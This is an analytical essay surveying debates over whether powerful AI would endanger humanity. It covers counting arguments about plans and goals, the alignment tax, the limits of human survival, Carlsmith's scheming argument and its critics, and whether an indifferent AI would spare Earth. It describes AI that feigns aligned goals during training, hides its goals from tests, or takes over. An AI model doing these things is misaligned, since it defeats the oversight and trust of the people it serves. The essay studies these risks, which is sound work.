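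Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from optimality, which means how close something is to the best possible answer, and that agents only turn this danger into action. Being an agent does not make a dog dangerous. In Veedrac's view, the danger arises when a system finds very good answers among a wide range of possible actions. Newton–Raphson, a method for finding where a mathematical function equals zero, is safe because it searches only among numbers.

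One reader objected that agency and optimisation power are not independent under any reasonable definition. The story partly supports this. Veedrac acknowledges that the model considers what the program would achieve, which is part of how an agent reasons. The model does this because its developers prompted and trained it to write what a clever, helpful assistant would. If they had trained it to prefer answers with predictable effects, it might have kept recommending online shops. The story therefore shows that a model could write a dangerous plan without lasting goals, but the danger still depends on how the model chooses its answers. The user's caution protects people less now that many AI systems run the code they write.

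### Most goals and most plans

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner argues that the set of possible plans is not enough to predict danger. He distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is about most goals, from what he calls success-conditioned convergence, the claim that most plans which achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. People often confuse the two, and Bensinger's claim is of the second kind.

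Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose that for nearly every goal the best plan is dangerous, but thousands of safe plans work nearly as well. Most goals would then favour a dangerous plan, although most successful plans would be safe. If instead the best plan were safe but thousands of slightly worse ones were dangerous, most successful plans would be dangerous, although most goals would favour a safe one.

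To illustrate the world's role, Turner describes a person who has only a few minutes in a long hallway, with a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other. The layout makes it impossible to eat both, whatever the person wants, but it does not determine which door they will choose or whether they will stay in the hallway.

Neither kind of convergence yields a prediction unless we know how likely an AI is to have each goal or produce each plan. That depends on its plan-generating process, meaning whatever determines which plans it produces and chooses. Turner calls this "AI psychology" and counts goals, rules of thumb and search methods as part of it. An AI with a strong aversion to lying, for example, would settle on different plans from one that hated people. Bensinger's procedure of drawing plans by length and keeping the successful ones is also an assumption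 about this process.

Giving every plan equal weight is still an assumption about how an AI chooses, and the result can depend on how one describes the plans. Bertrand's paradox is a similar case, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a given length depends on the method used to pick the chord.

A commenter noted that Turner defines psychology so broadly that the term covers any set of probabilities over ways of behaving. This makes Turner's conclusion hard to deny, but it also means Bensinger could accept it and still expect catastrophe. Bensinger's prediction depends on both the count of plans and his separate premise that current training leads to systems resembling random plans.

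### The alignment tax

Turner says that people who locate the danger in the task are assuming a particular planner, which always chooses the plan with the highest chance of success. One can compare it with a planner that does the same but considers only safe plans. The alignment tax is the success that the second planner gives up:

Alignment tax = (chance of success of the best plan) − (chance of success of the best safe plan)

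For example, if the best plan has a 90% chance of working and the best safe plan has an 85% chance, the tax is 5 percentage points. The definition assumes that the planner can identify safe plans, which may be difficult in practice.

At one extreme, no safe plan works. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever. Any AI that succeeds at this does harm, so the danger is in the task. Turner notes that Bensinger does not claim this about whole-brain emulation. At the other extreme, a safe plan works as well as any other and is easy to find. The tax is then zero, and any danger comes entirely from how the AI chooses its plan.

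Most tasks presumably fall between these extremes, where the choice of plan depends on both the size of the tax and how much of it the planner will accept. A planner willing to give up to 10 points of success for safety would choose the safe plan if the tax were 5 points and the dangerous one if it were 50. Turner points out that calling the tax high is a claim about the world, and that assuming an AI will refuse to accept it requires a further claim about the AI. One might reply that companies will prefer systems that refuse, because those systems succeed more often and make more money. He regards this as a separate argument about economic competition.

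Better planning can increase or decrease the effect that restricting an AI system to safe plans has on its chance of success. Suppose a weak planner can find only safe plans, and the best of them has a 40% chance of success. The restriction makes no difference. If the planner improves and discovers a dangerous plan with a 90% chance, the restriction lowers its chance of success by 50 percentage points. If it improves further and finds a safe plan with an 85% chance, the restriction lowers it by only 5 points.

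### Weighing the plans

Simple arithmetic shows how the number of dangerous plans and the plan-generating process combine. Let w(p) be the probability that the process produces plan p. Then:

Chance of harm given success = (total w of dangerous successful plans) ÷ (total w of all successful plans)

Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed, 990 of them dangerous and 10 safe. If the process is equally likely to produce each one, the chance of harm is 990/1,000, or 99%. If it is 1,000 times as likely to produce any given safe plan as any given dangerous one, the chance is 990/(990 + 10,000), or about 9%.

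| How strongly the process favours each safe plan | Chance of harm given success |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 99% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 99 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 9% |
| 100,000 times | 0.1% |

The set of plans is the same in every row, so the risk could be almost any level even if 99% of successful plans are dangerous. But the proportion of dangerous plans still matters, because it determines how strongly the process must favour safe ones to keep the risk low. If dangerous plans outnumbered safe ones by a billion to one, a process that was a thousand times more likely to pick each safe plan than each dangerous one would still do harm almost every time it succeeded.

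People who check plans before using them also change the weights. Suppose that all plans start with equal weights, and that the checkers approve every safe plan but miss the danger in 1% of the dangerous ones. They would approve the 10 safe plans and about 10 of the roughly 1,000 dangerous ones, so half of the plans they approved would be dangerous. Checkers who catch 99% of dangerous plans can therefore still give poor protection when safe plans are rare.

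### When counting gives the right answer

One commenter answered Turner with an analogy from physics. An opening with a sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, and the simplest explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, the chance is about 14% for 100 particles, less than 0.1% for 1,000 and less than one in 10²² for 10,000, and a real container holds far more particles than that.

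In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door quickly enough to let them through in only one direction. The result depends on how the door closes, just as Turner says an AI's plan depends on its psychology. But counting the arrangements still explains why an ordinary person fails to do this. Similarly, if most successful plans are lethal, that might explain why ordinary attempts to build powerful AI would end badly, even if some special process could avoid that outcome. The commenter was unsure whether the two cases are alike, but thought critics of the argument need to do more than show that a safer process is possible.

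Turner replied that how much psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. He still denied that the set of plans could be the problem independently of how people draw plans from it.

The analogy shows that Turner's point does not settle the matter, but physicists have a good reason for treating the arrangements of a gas as equally likely. The particles mix thoroughly, nothing steers them to one side, and experiments confirm the predictions. Bridges are different because engineers pick designs that stand. Most physically possible designs would collapse, yet newly finished bridges nearly always stay up. Pessimists can reply that engineers know how to design a bridge that stands, while nobody yet knows how to design a safe superhuman planner. Which comparison is better depends on whether, and how strongly, training steers AI systems towards safe plans.

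### What training favours

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected to Bensinger that training does not pick at random from all the networks that do well on the training data. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps that reduce its errors. This makes some kinds of network much more likely than others. One defender of Bensinger answered that training still samples at random, only with a different bias. Pope replied that this describes any training process, so a prediction of doom has to specify the bias and explain how it differs from the bias in human learning.

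In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that AI systems will probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, as humans do. He compares this with real-world data, which usually fill only a small part of the space of possible data. He also thinks that networks trained on human text learn to generalise somewhat like people do.

Training can produce results very different from what a count of the possible outputs would suggest. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, for example, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word sequences, nearly all of them nonsense. Language models still write sensible sentences because training makes them vastly more likely. But developers have vast numbers of sensible sentences to train on, and no examples of plans that led to whole-brain emulation. Bensinger adds that developers cannot use real examples of an AI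 killing people to train it not to, and that novel scientific work would take the system far beyond the situations it was trained in.

He also doubts that imitating people makes a system like them. A weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud, and he expects that a system able to imitate humans well enough to emulate a brain would be a complicated, alien process that happens to be good at imitation. Yet he concedes that neither random plans nor human plans are a very good model of the plans machine-learning systems make. One of his readers suggested a more modest argument, that networks lack many features of human biology and culture, so their plans will differ from human plans much more than people's plans differ from one another's. This version is easier to defend, but it still needs evidence that the differences would make the plans lethal.

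Ngo made the more basic objection that agents trying to achieve goals are the main worry, whereas Bensinger had called it a misconception that AI is dangerous because of something murky about agents. A single written plan may fail at the first surprise, but an agent can make another and keep going. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that reasoning about how to bring about results is a major source of danger, but only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. He thought there was a real chance that developers would aim it well enough to avoid an existential catastrophe without much special effort.

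### Selecting hard for success

Turner allows that a weaker claim might still be true: developers who optimise hard for success will, by default, get plan-generating processes that choose dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common. This conjecture is still about psychology, since it predicts what kind of psychology such training will produce.

Suppose that a system comes up with a dangerous plan only once in every thousand tries, but that every dangerous plan is more likely to work than any safe one. If the system generates n plans and keeps the one most likely to succeed, the chance that it keeps a dangerous one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

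| Plans considered (n) | Chance of choosing a dangerous plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% |

The system starts with a strong tendency towards safe plans and never acquires a harmful goal, but wider search overcomes that tendency. The risk at each step stays below n times the original risk, which is the same kind of limit that quantilizers have. The proportion of dangerous plans determines how much the system must search before it is likely to find one.

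Checking the plans before selection would delay the problem. If checkers removed 99% of the dangerous plans, the system would have to consider about 100,000 plans instead of 1,000 to reach a 63% risk. Checkers would do better if they became more accurate as the system considered more plans, or if the score penalized harm.

The result also depends on dangerous plans having the best chance of success. If they worked no better than safe ones, the risk would stay at 0.1% however many plans the system considered. A system looking for a proof that a computer will check gains little by deceiving anyone, so the alignment tax on that task is probably small. Turner's conjecture is more plausible for a task like increasing a company's market share, where competitors, regulators and the system's own supervisors may be obstacles.

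## How much of the space of outcomes humans could survive

A plan that gathers power and removes obstacles kills everyone only if it leads to a world in which people cannot live. Many writers think nearly all possible worlds are like this, so they infer that a planner strong enough to remake the Earth would probably end human life unless someone took great care to make it safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls this reasoning the Human Fragility Argument and applies it to "prepotent" AI, which would transform the whole Earth in ways humans could not stop or reverse.

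### Arrangements, histories and goals

People who say that few outcomes are survivable may be counting arrangements of matter, courses of history or goals. An arrangement of matter is a snapshot of the world at one moment, and a course of history is a series of these snapshots starting from the present. A goal counts as survivable if humans would stay alive while a capable planner pursued it.

The survivable share can differ greatly depending on whether we count arrangements of the world, possible histories, or goals a planner might have. Imagine a world with ten switches, all on today, in which people can live only while all ten stay on. The switches have 1,024 possible arrangements, and people survive in one. If at most one switch ever changes, there are eleven possible histories, and people survive in one. Now suppose a planner wants one particular switch to be on or off, and touches nothing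 else. It could have 20 such goals. Ten are already satisfied, so people would survive if the planner had any of those ten, which is half of the possible goals.

This last share depends on the planner leaving the other switches alone. If turning them off gave the planner energy or protected it from interference, it might do so even if its goal was already satisfied. The share of survivable goals could then fall to zero, even though people would still survive in exactly one arrangement.

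Histories also differ from arrangements in that people have to survive every stage. If the conditions for life had a 99.9% chance of lasting through each year, they would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. People could also go extinct in a world that stays habitable. *ARCHES* describes a case in which humanity could at every point prevent its own extinction but never does, and it sets such cases aside to focus on involuntary extinction.

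MIRI and *ARCHES* mostly discuss states of the world, while Carlsmith and Yudkowsky often discuss goals. The claim that humans could survive in only a small fraction of possible arrangements of atoms is the easiest to show, but it is also the least informative about AI, because no planner picks an arrangement at random.

### Survival and a good future

A future in which humans survive may still be bad. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that any future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit human morals in detail. He thought losing a single component of those morals could be enough to cause this. For example, a mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued good feelings but not the things they are about might feel that it had found love or made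 a discovery when it had done neither. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this was possible.

*Complexity of value* compares leaving out one human value to dialling a phone number with one wrong digit, which does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. The comparison is about how good the future would be, not whether people would survive, and a future of endless repetition could still be full of living people. Someone can also care about the future of humanity without requiring biological survival. *ARCHES* leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if only digital copies of human minds remained.

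People can expect humanity to survive but lose most of what the future could offer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that one of its authors, the philosopher William MacAskill, puts the expected value of the future at 5–10% of what it could be, assuming that humanity survives. An argument that value is fragile supports a prediction of extinction only if it also shows that a planner's goals would lead it to kill people.

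### What human bodies need

*ARCHES* argues that a large enough change in oxygen, liquid water, air pressure, temperature, radiation, poisons or the supply of digestible food would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans. Machines can tolerate a much wider range of conditions, and already work in the deep sea, in space and on Mars, where people would need machines to keep them alive.

Researchers have studied the limits of heat in detail. Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, modelled the conditions that would raise a woman's core temperature from 37 °C to 43 °C, at which point death from heat stroke is almost certain. They found these limits for six hours in the shade:

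| Relative humidity | Highest survivable air temperature, young adults | Highest survivable air temperature, adults over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2 °C | 46.4 °C |
| 25% | 49.9 °C | 45.4 °C |
| 50% | 43.3 °C | 42.1 °C |
| 100% | 34.3 °C | 34.0 °C |

Humid air is more dangerous because sweat evaporates less easily. Older adults sweat less, which matters most in dry heat. Many people would die at temperatures below the model's limit because it covers only heat stroke and leaves out deaths from heart or kidney failure.

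People become uncomfortable long before they reach these limits. Filingeri and Koch Esteves (2025) calculate in *How hot is too hot for people?* that a young adult sitting indoors in ordinary clothes would start to feel slightly warm between 26 °C and 27 °C at 50% humidity. That is about 17 °C below the temperature that would cause death within six hours.

Crossing a survival limit in one place would not end humanity. Climate researchers often set the limit at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, when evaporation cannot cool the air below 35 °C. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites an estimate that some places would exceed this limit every year only after average global warming of 5–7 °C. Later models suggested that the Persian Gulf and South Asia could exceed it after 3–4 °C of warming, though not every year. Such heat could kill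 huge numbers of people and still leave much of the Earth habitable.

Humans can also adapt to low oxygen. More than 50,000 people live in La Rinconada, a gold-mining city in Peru at 5,100–5,300 metres, according to *Effect of chronic high‐altitude hypoxia on retinal vascular phenotype*. *Performance in the Six-Minute Walking Test Does Not Discriminate Excessive Erythrocytosis Patients* reports that the oxygen pressure there can be as low as half its sea-level value and that about 14% of residents have chronic mountain sickness. For tunnel workers, *Study on Oxygen Supply Standard for Physical Health of Construction Personnel* sets the life-support threshold at the equivalent of 12% oxygen at sea level, where the normal level is 21%. The air reaches this threshold at about 4,600 metres, well below La Rinconada. But *Global and country-level estimates of human population at high altitude*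 estimates that only about 310,000 people, or 0.004% of the world's population, live at 5,000 metres or above.

It is harder to give a single limit for food, because the plants and animals people eat have their own limits. A change in the climate or soil that people could easily tolerate might still starve them.

Given these limits, humans could plausibly survive in only a tiny share of physically possible arrangements. The surface of Venus, for example, is hotter than 450 °C. *ARCHES* argues that an arbitrary prepotent AI would probably make the Earth unsurvivable, just as an arbitrary planet would probably be unsurvivable. However, an AI would start from a planet that already suits humans.

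### What the arithmetic assumes

Because people need many things at once, survival can be very unlikely even when each need has a fair chance of being met. If survival depends on twenty independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of holding, the probability that all twenty hold is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. *ARCHES* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that each route to an unsurvivable world may be unlikely but that there are many of them.

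The answer depends heavily on the chance given to each condition. If each held 99% of the time, all twenty would hold 82% of the time. It also depends on the conditions being independent, and many are not. Plants, for instance, provide both food and oxygen. Suppose each condition has a 1 in 2 chance of holding. If the twenty came in four independent groups of five that always held or failed together, the chance of all twenty holding would be 1 in 16. If all twenty always held or failed together, it would be 1 in 2.

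An AI's choices could also make the conditions hold or fail together. Most will continue to hold if it leaves the Earth mostly alone, but many may fail at once if it covers the planet with machinery. The chance of survival would then depend mainly on whether the AI transforms the Earth.

The calculation also ignores the starting point. Suppose that each of the twenty conditions is now in the middle of its survivable range, so that it can move the same distance in either direction before people die. Call this distance the margin. Now suppose that each condition shifts independently by a random amount, up to some maximum in either direction:

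| Maximum shift, as a multiple of the margin | Chance that all twenty conditions still hold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.05 | 38% |
| 1.1 | 15% |
| 1.5 | About 1 in 3,300 |
| 2 | About 1 in a million |

The survivable share of the space never changes in this example. A planner that cannot push any condition past its margin kills nobody, whatever its goal, but the danger rises very quickly once it can. This is one way better planning could matter, because a more capable planner can usually change more conditions and change them further.

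But a capable planner does not have to make large changes, and it does not make them at random. *ARCHES* accepts that an AI system's creators might set limits that kept the Earth habitable and have them permanently enforced. It cites studies of organisations that have run dangerous systems for decades without incident, but also the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which predicts that complex systems will fail catastrophically if their parts depend closely on one another. It doesn't estimate how much care would be enough. Whether an indifferent AI would leave the Earth habitable without such limits depends partly on how much doing so would interfere with its goals.

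### How different an AI's values can be

Developers want AI systems to have goals that resemble human values, so it matters how much the two can differ before the result is catastrophic. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that some difference must be safe because humans differ from one another. Human values cover a region of possible values, and even one person might end up in different parts of it depending on how they reflected. If an AI's values fell within this region, a future it controlled might be no worse for you than one controlled by other people.

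Grace adds that the safe region may extend beyond human values. Most cruel people do little serious harm, because laws and other incentives make it unprofitable. Such incentives might also restrain an AI whose values were somewhat worse than ours, though she expects the safe region outside human values to be smaller for more capable systems.

Training might also bring an AI's values very close to ours. Grace gives two reasons why it might not. First, developers have only a limited number of examples to train on, so the AI may learn something slightly different from what they intended, though more data should reduce this error. Second, the AI might pretend to have the intended values while holding others, which could be almost anything. If developers can avoid this pretense, she thinks the remaining difference could be very small.

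Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's use of the word "fragile". His examples remove a whole component of human values, such as boredom, but systems that learn from data tend to make smaller errors. Human faces would also be fragile by his reasoning, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, and Grace compares this to a person trying to write down all human values from memory. She says she cannot describe a slight difference from human values that would be a disaster.

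In the example with three shared goods, welfare fell without limit only when the proxy left out a good altogether, which supports her distinction between small errors and missing components.

The comparison with faces is less convincing for a planner that searches very hard. An image generator produces typical faces, while a planner looks for whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The reward models that Gao and colleagues tested scored ordinary answers reasonably well, but optimising strongly against them still exposed their errors.

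Grace also argues that an AI has a reason to transform the Earth only if it cares enough about results that take a long time to arrive. Someone who wants above all to win a timed chess game, for example, should not spend that time earning money for chess lessons. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little commercial reason to build systems with very long-term goals. Many AI systems would then have strange goals but no reason to take over. But a takeover that took only months might also help with fairly short-term goals, so this protection depends partly on how quickly an AI could gain power.

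### Whether rare means unlikely

Even if humans could survive only a small fraction of possible outcomes, the chance of getting one of them may still be reasonably high. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Similarly, only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings, but wings have evolved more than once.

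A commenter in the online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay explained the pessimistic view with the example of a lottery ticket, which will probably lose because of "big space, small target, poor aim". The outcomes in the space and in the target can be counted, at least in principle. The aim depends on how people build AI systems, and a good enough aim can make up for a very small target. *ARCHES* likewise says that the risk depends on the distribution the AI is drawn from, which depends on how much effort people put into safety.

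Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to inferring an outcome's probability from the number of ways it could occur. They mainly criticize Carlsmith's argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. Carlsmith argues that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later, while a model that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. Carlsmith took the greater number of possible schemers as a reason to expect training to produce one.

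Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks cannot learn. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. There are many more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network that generalises must give the right answers to new examples, while one that overfits can give almost any answers. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

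They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100,000,000 functions that assign a sum to each pair. Researchers trained the network on only 992 examples. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. The share of these that also get at least half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet the trained network generalised to pairs it had not seen.

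Networks that do well on their training data but badly on everything else are fairly easy to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new examples. There were many of these bad networks, often close to good ones in the space of possible parameters. Ordinary training that started nearby still led to a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

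Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which holds that all possibilities deserve equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, we would wrongly expect dice to balance on a corner often. If we applied it to just two possibilities, "it happens" and "it does not", we would give every event a 50% chance.

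Belrose and Pope consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to save the principle of indifference by applying it only to the variables that explain the others. If goals explain an AI's behaviour, then perhaps we could count goals even though we could not count behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are only a way for people to summarise patterns of behaviour. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and they think no hidden fact determines which of the two it is aiming at. On this view, developers need to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet, and do not also have to find the right goal among countless others.

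They also argue that a system with an explicit objective inside it might not scheme. Suppose a hospital system generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier trained on past cases rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considers enough plans, it might tell staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They think it would be very unlikely to propose blackmailing the hospital's managers, because such plans lack the features the classifier has learned to associate with safety.

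This example gives a reason to doubt that strong search always leads to a takeover, but the search still produces a harmful plan, because patients would not get their operations. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Even if they are right, optimising an incomplete objective could still be unsafe.

### Carlsmith's reply

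Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but denied that networks' success at generalising settles the matter. He prefers a looser version of his argument, which is only that scheming deserves substantial weight because it could arise in many ways and there is no strong evidence against it.

He gives the example of a man called Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we don't know what Bob likes, it seems reasonable to think he probably went to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf on another day, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess that he went to the cinema, but that mistake is little evidence of which restaurant he chose.

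Similarly, Carlsmith argues that a counting argument that fails for overfitting might still be useful for scheming. The success of neural networks would be evidence against scheming if it showed that training favours some property that schemers lack. If training favours simplicity, he worries that it might favour schemers, because they can have very simple goals. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous, and they cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it saw subtle signs that it could escape.

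Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh the count, so he and his critics disagree mainly about what to believe until we have that evidence. He also points out that most people use something like indifference when they know very little. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, we do not give any particular resident a 50% chance of guilt just because they either did it or did not.

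Later comments on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count networks. Training searches through networks, and many different networks can compute the same function. Simple functions leave more of a network's parameters free to vary, so more networks compute them. Suppose that a network is a string of 30 bits and that a simple rule for addition fixes only 10 of them. About a million networks then compute this rule, while only four compute a complicated rule that fixes 28 bits. More networks would compute the simple rule than 100,000 such complicated rules put together, so counting networks could correctly predict that trained networks generalise.

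This saves the counting argument by changing what is counted, but it does not show that the new count favours dangerous goals. One commenter also asked why counting still matters once simplicity determines the weights. The commenter noted that after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that a coin's chance of landing heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong. Something similar happened with the agent in CoinRun, which had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. When the coin was randomly moved in a few per cent of training levels, the agent largely learned to seek it, even though countless other goals still fitted the training.

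Defenders of the counting argument reply that the agent in CoinRun could not have schemed. A far more capable system might collect every coin in training to serve some other goal, so moving the coins would not distinguish that goal from the intended one. This is a good reason not to extend the CoinRun result to every future system. It also means the count of goals matters only for systems that can understand their training and plan around it.

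### Bertrand's paradox

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave a famous example of how the answer can depend on what we count. Draw a circle and, inside it, a triangle with three equal sides whose corners touch the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is it that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Three ways of drawing the chord give three answers:

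- **Pick both ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end is on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
- **Pick a random point along a radius.** Draw the chord through this point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
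- **Pick a random midpoint inside the circle.** The chord is longer than a side if this point is less than half a radius from the centre. The area within that distance is a quarter of the circle, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method of choosing the chord treats its own possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until someone specifies the method. Likewise, the share of AI systems that would leave humans alive depends on whether we count goals, written descriptions of goals, settings of a network's parameters or ways of behaving. Even the world with ten switches gave three very different shares.

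### Selection and rare things

A critic of counting arguments began an online exchange about this comparison in 2026. The critic likened a count of goals to a Mercator map, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. AI systems are complicated, and describing each by its goal alone could similarly distort the proportions.

One defender replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals will be rare under almost any measure that does not build in a lot of specific information about human values. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since it infers that what holds under most measures also holds under the right one. The defender then suggested a concrete case, counting all the possible parameter settings of an enormous neural network. Some settings would produce a superintelligent system, the defender argued, but only an extremely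 small fraction of those systems would be friendly.

The critic thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but gave a biological example to show why it might not predict much. Of all the possible organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse that DNA could produce, hardly any would have legs, and most might be little more than blobs of brain. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common on Earth, because evolution selected for legs. The critic thought nobody yet knew how hard it would be to create a selection process that makes not killing humans equally common.

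Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, draws a similar lesson from arguments against evolution. Evolution can make new proteins by modifying existing ones, so it doesn't matter that, by creationists' calculations, a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so modifying one to get the other is fairly easy. AI developers also start from something that exists, namely earlier AI systems and human-produced data. Gyges concludes that they should study which systems they can reach from those starting points, since the number of all possible minds is irrelevant.

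These examples show that selection can make rare things common, but they do not show what AI training selects for. Legs spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Concern for human survival would spread in training only if it helped systems score better, or came with something else that did. An AI that behaved well only while people were watching might score just as well as one that always behaved well. Engineers can also test aircraft and correct the designs that crash, but nobody could correct an AI's design after it had killed everyone.

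MIRI's case rests partly on its argument that training leaves a system's goals hard to predict, so Gyges oversimplifies the case by treating all of it as a claim about random draws from the space of minds. But MIRI can't get from "hard to predict" to "almost certainly lethal" without a claim about how likely training is to produce lethal goals, and the number of possible goals doesn't establish that likelihood.

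By the end of the exchange, the two sides were closer than their opening positions suggested. The critic accepted that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers really train AI. The defender had said that almost all the work lies in finding out how training changes the odds, and illustrated this with made-up numbers in which a random superintelligent network had an astronomically small chance of being friendly, training on existing data raised this to about 20%, and further training raised it to perhaps 50%. As the example shows, someone can accept an extreme count and still be unsure whether AI will be dangerous.

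### Evidence that could settle the measure

The most direct evidence would come from training many systems on the same data from different random starting points, then putting them in new situations where different goals would lead to different behaviour. The share of systems that followed each goal would estimate the probabilities that the counting arguments are used to guess. If 1% of training runs produced a dangerous goal that always showed up in the tests, researchers would have about a 5% chance of missing it in 300 runs.

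Researchers could also vary the training. In CoinRun, a few examples with the coin in a different place changed what the agent learned. If more capable systems needed about as few examples to correct a wrong goal, this would suggest that training favours the intended goals. If they needed many more, or if each correction led to a new error, the large number of unintended goals would matter more. Researchers would need to test stronger search separately, since it can overcome a tendency towards safe plans.

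A system that hides its goal is the hardest case, because it would pass any test it recognised. Three hundred safe results could mean that training had produced 300 safe systems or 300 unsafe systems that recognised the test. To tell these apart, researchers would need tests that the systems could not distinguish from real use, or a way to identify goals from a network's internal workings.

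## Whether a powerful, indifferent AI would leave humans alive

A planner that is too powerful for people to stop and places no value on human life might still leave people alone if it gained nothing by killing them. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would gain something, as long as more resources would help it achieve its goals.

Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI could use this energy to think faster and launch space probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. The gain is small, since solar panels on the same ground would collect as much in ten days. But an AI that cared nothing for people would take the energy whenever it gained more than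 it spent, and it could use the Sun's far larger supply as well.

People could also die from the side effects of an AI's projects. If the AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all the sunlight, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, thinks damage to the climate from very rapid industrial growth is a more plausible danger.

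Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might seriously rival the first even if people could not. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival. Carl Shulman, another researcher, disagreed. He estimated that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves.

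In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "indifference" in a safer sense, to mean that an AI has no reason to destroy humanity, even as a means to another goal. Such an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space. But they doubt that this would protect people for long. An AI doing mathematics would still run on computers, which use scarce resources. If an AI left the Earth without harming anyone, companies would build another that they could use.

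### A little sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development argue that the solar system is so big that a superintelligent AI would not need the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area πr², where r is its radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore:

r²/(4d²) = (6.4 million metres)² ÷ (4 × (150 billion metres)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

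The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for that light to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to pay.

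Commenters objected that Arnault does give money to charity, and that asking to keep the one planet humanity already has is more sympathetic than asking for cash. Another commenter answered that every earlier AI system could make a similar request. Yudkowsky says his point is only that an AI wouldn't want to spare humanity just because doing so would take few resources. If an AI did want to keep people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

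Many optimists agree that everyone would die if AI systems held effectively all power and had no motive of any kind to keep people alive. Ryan Greenblatt accepts this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), but he thinks such complete indifference is unlikely, either because the systems would care slightly about people or because someone else would give the systems a reason to spare them.

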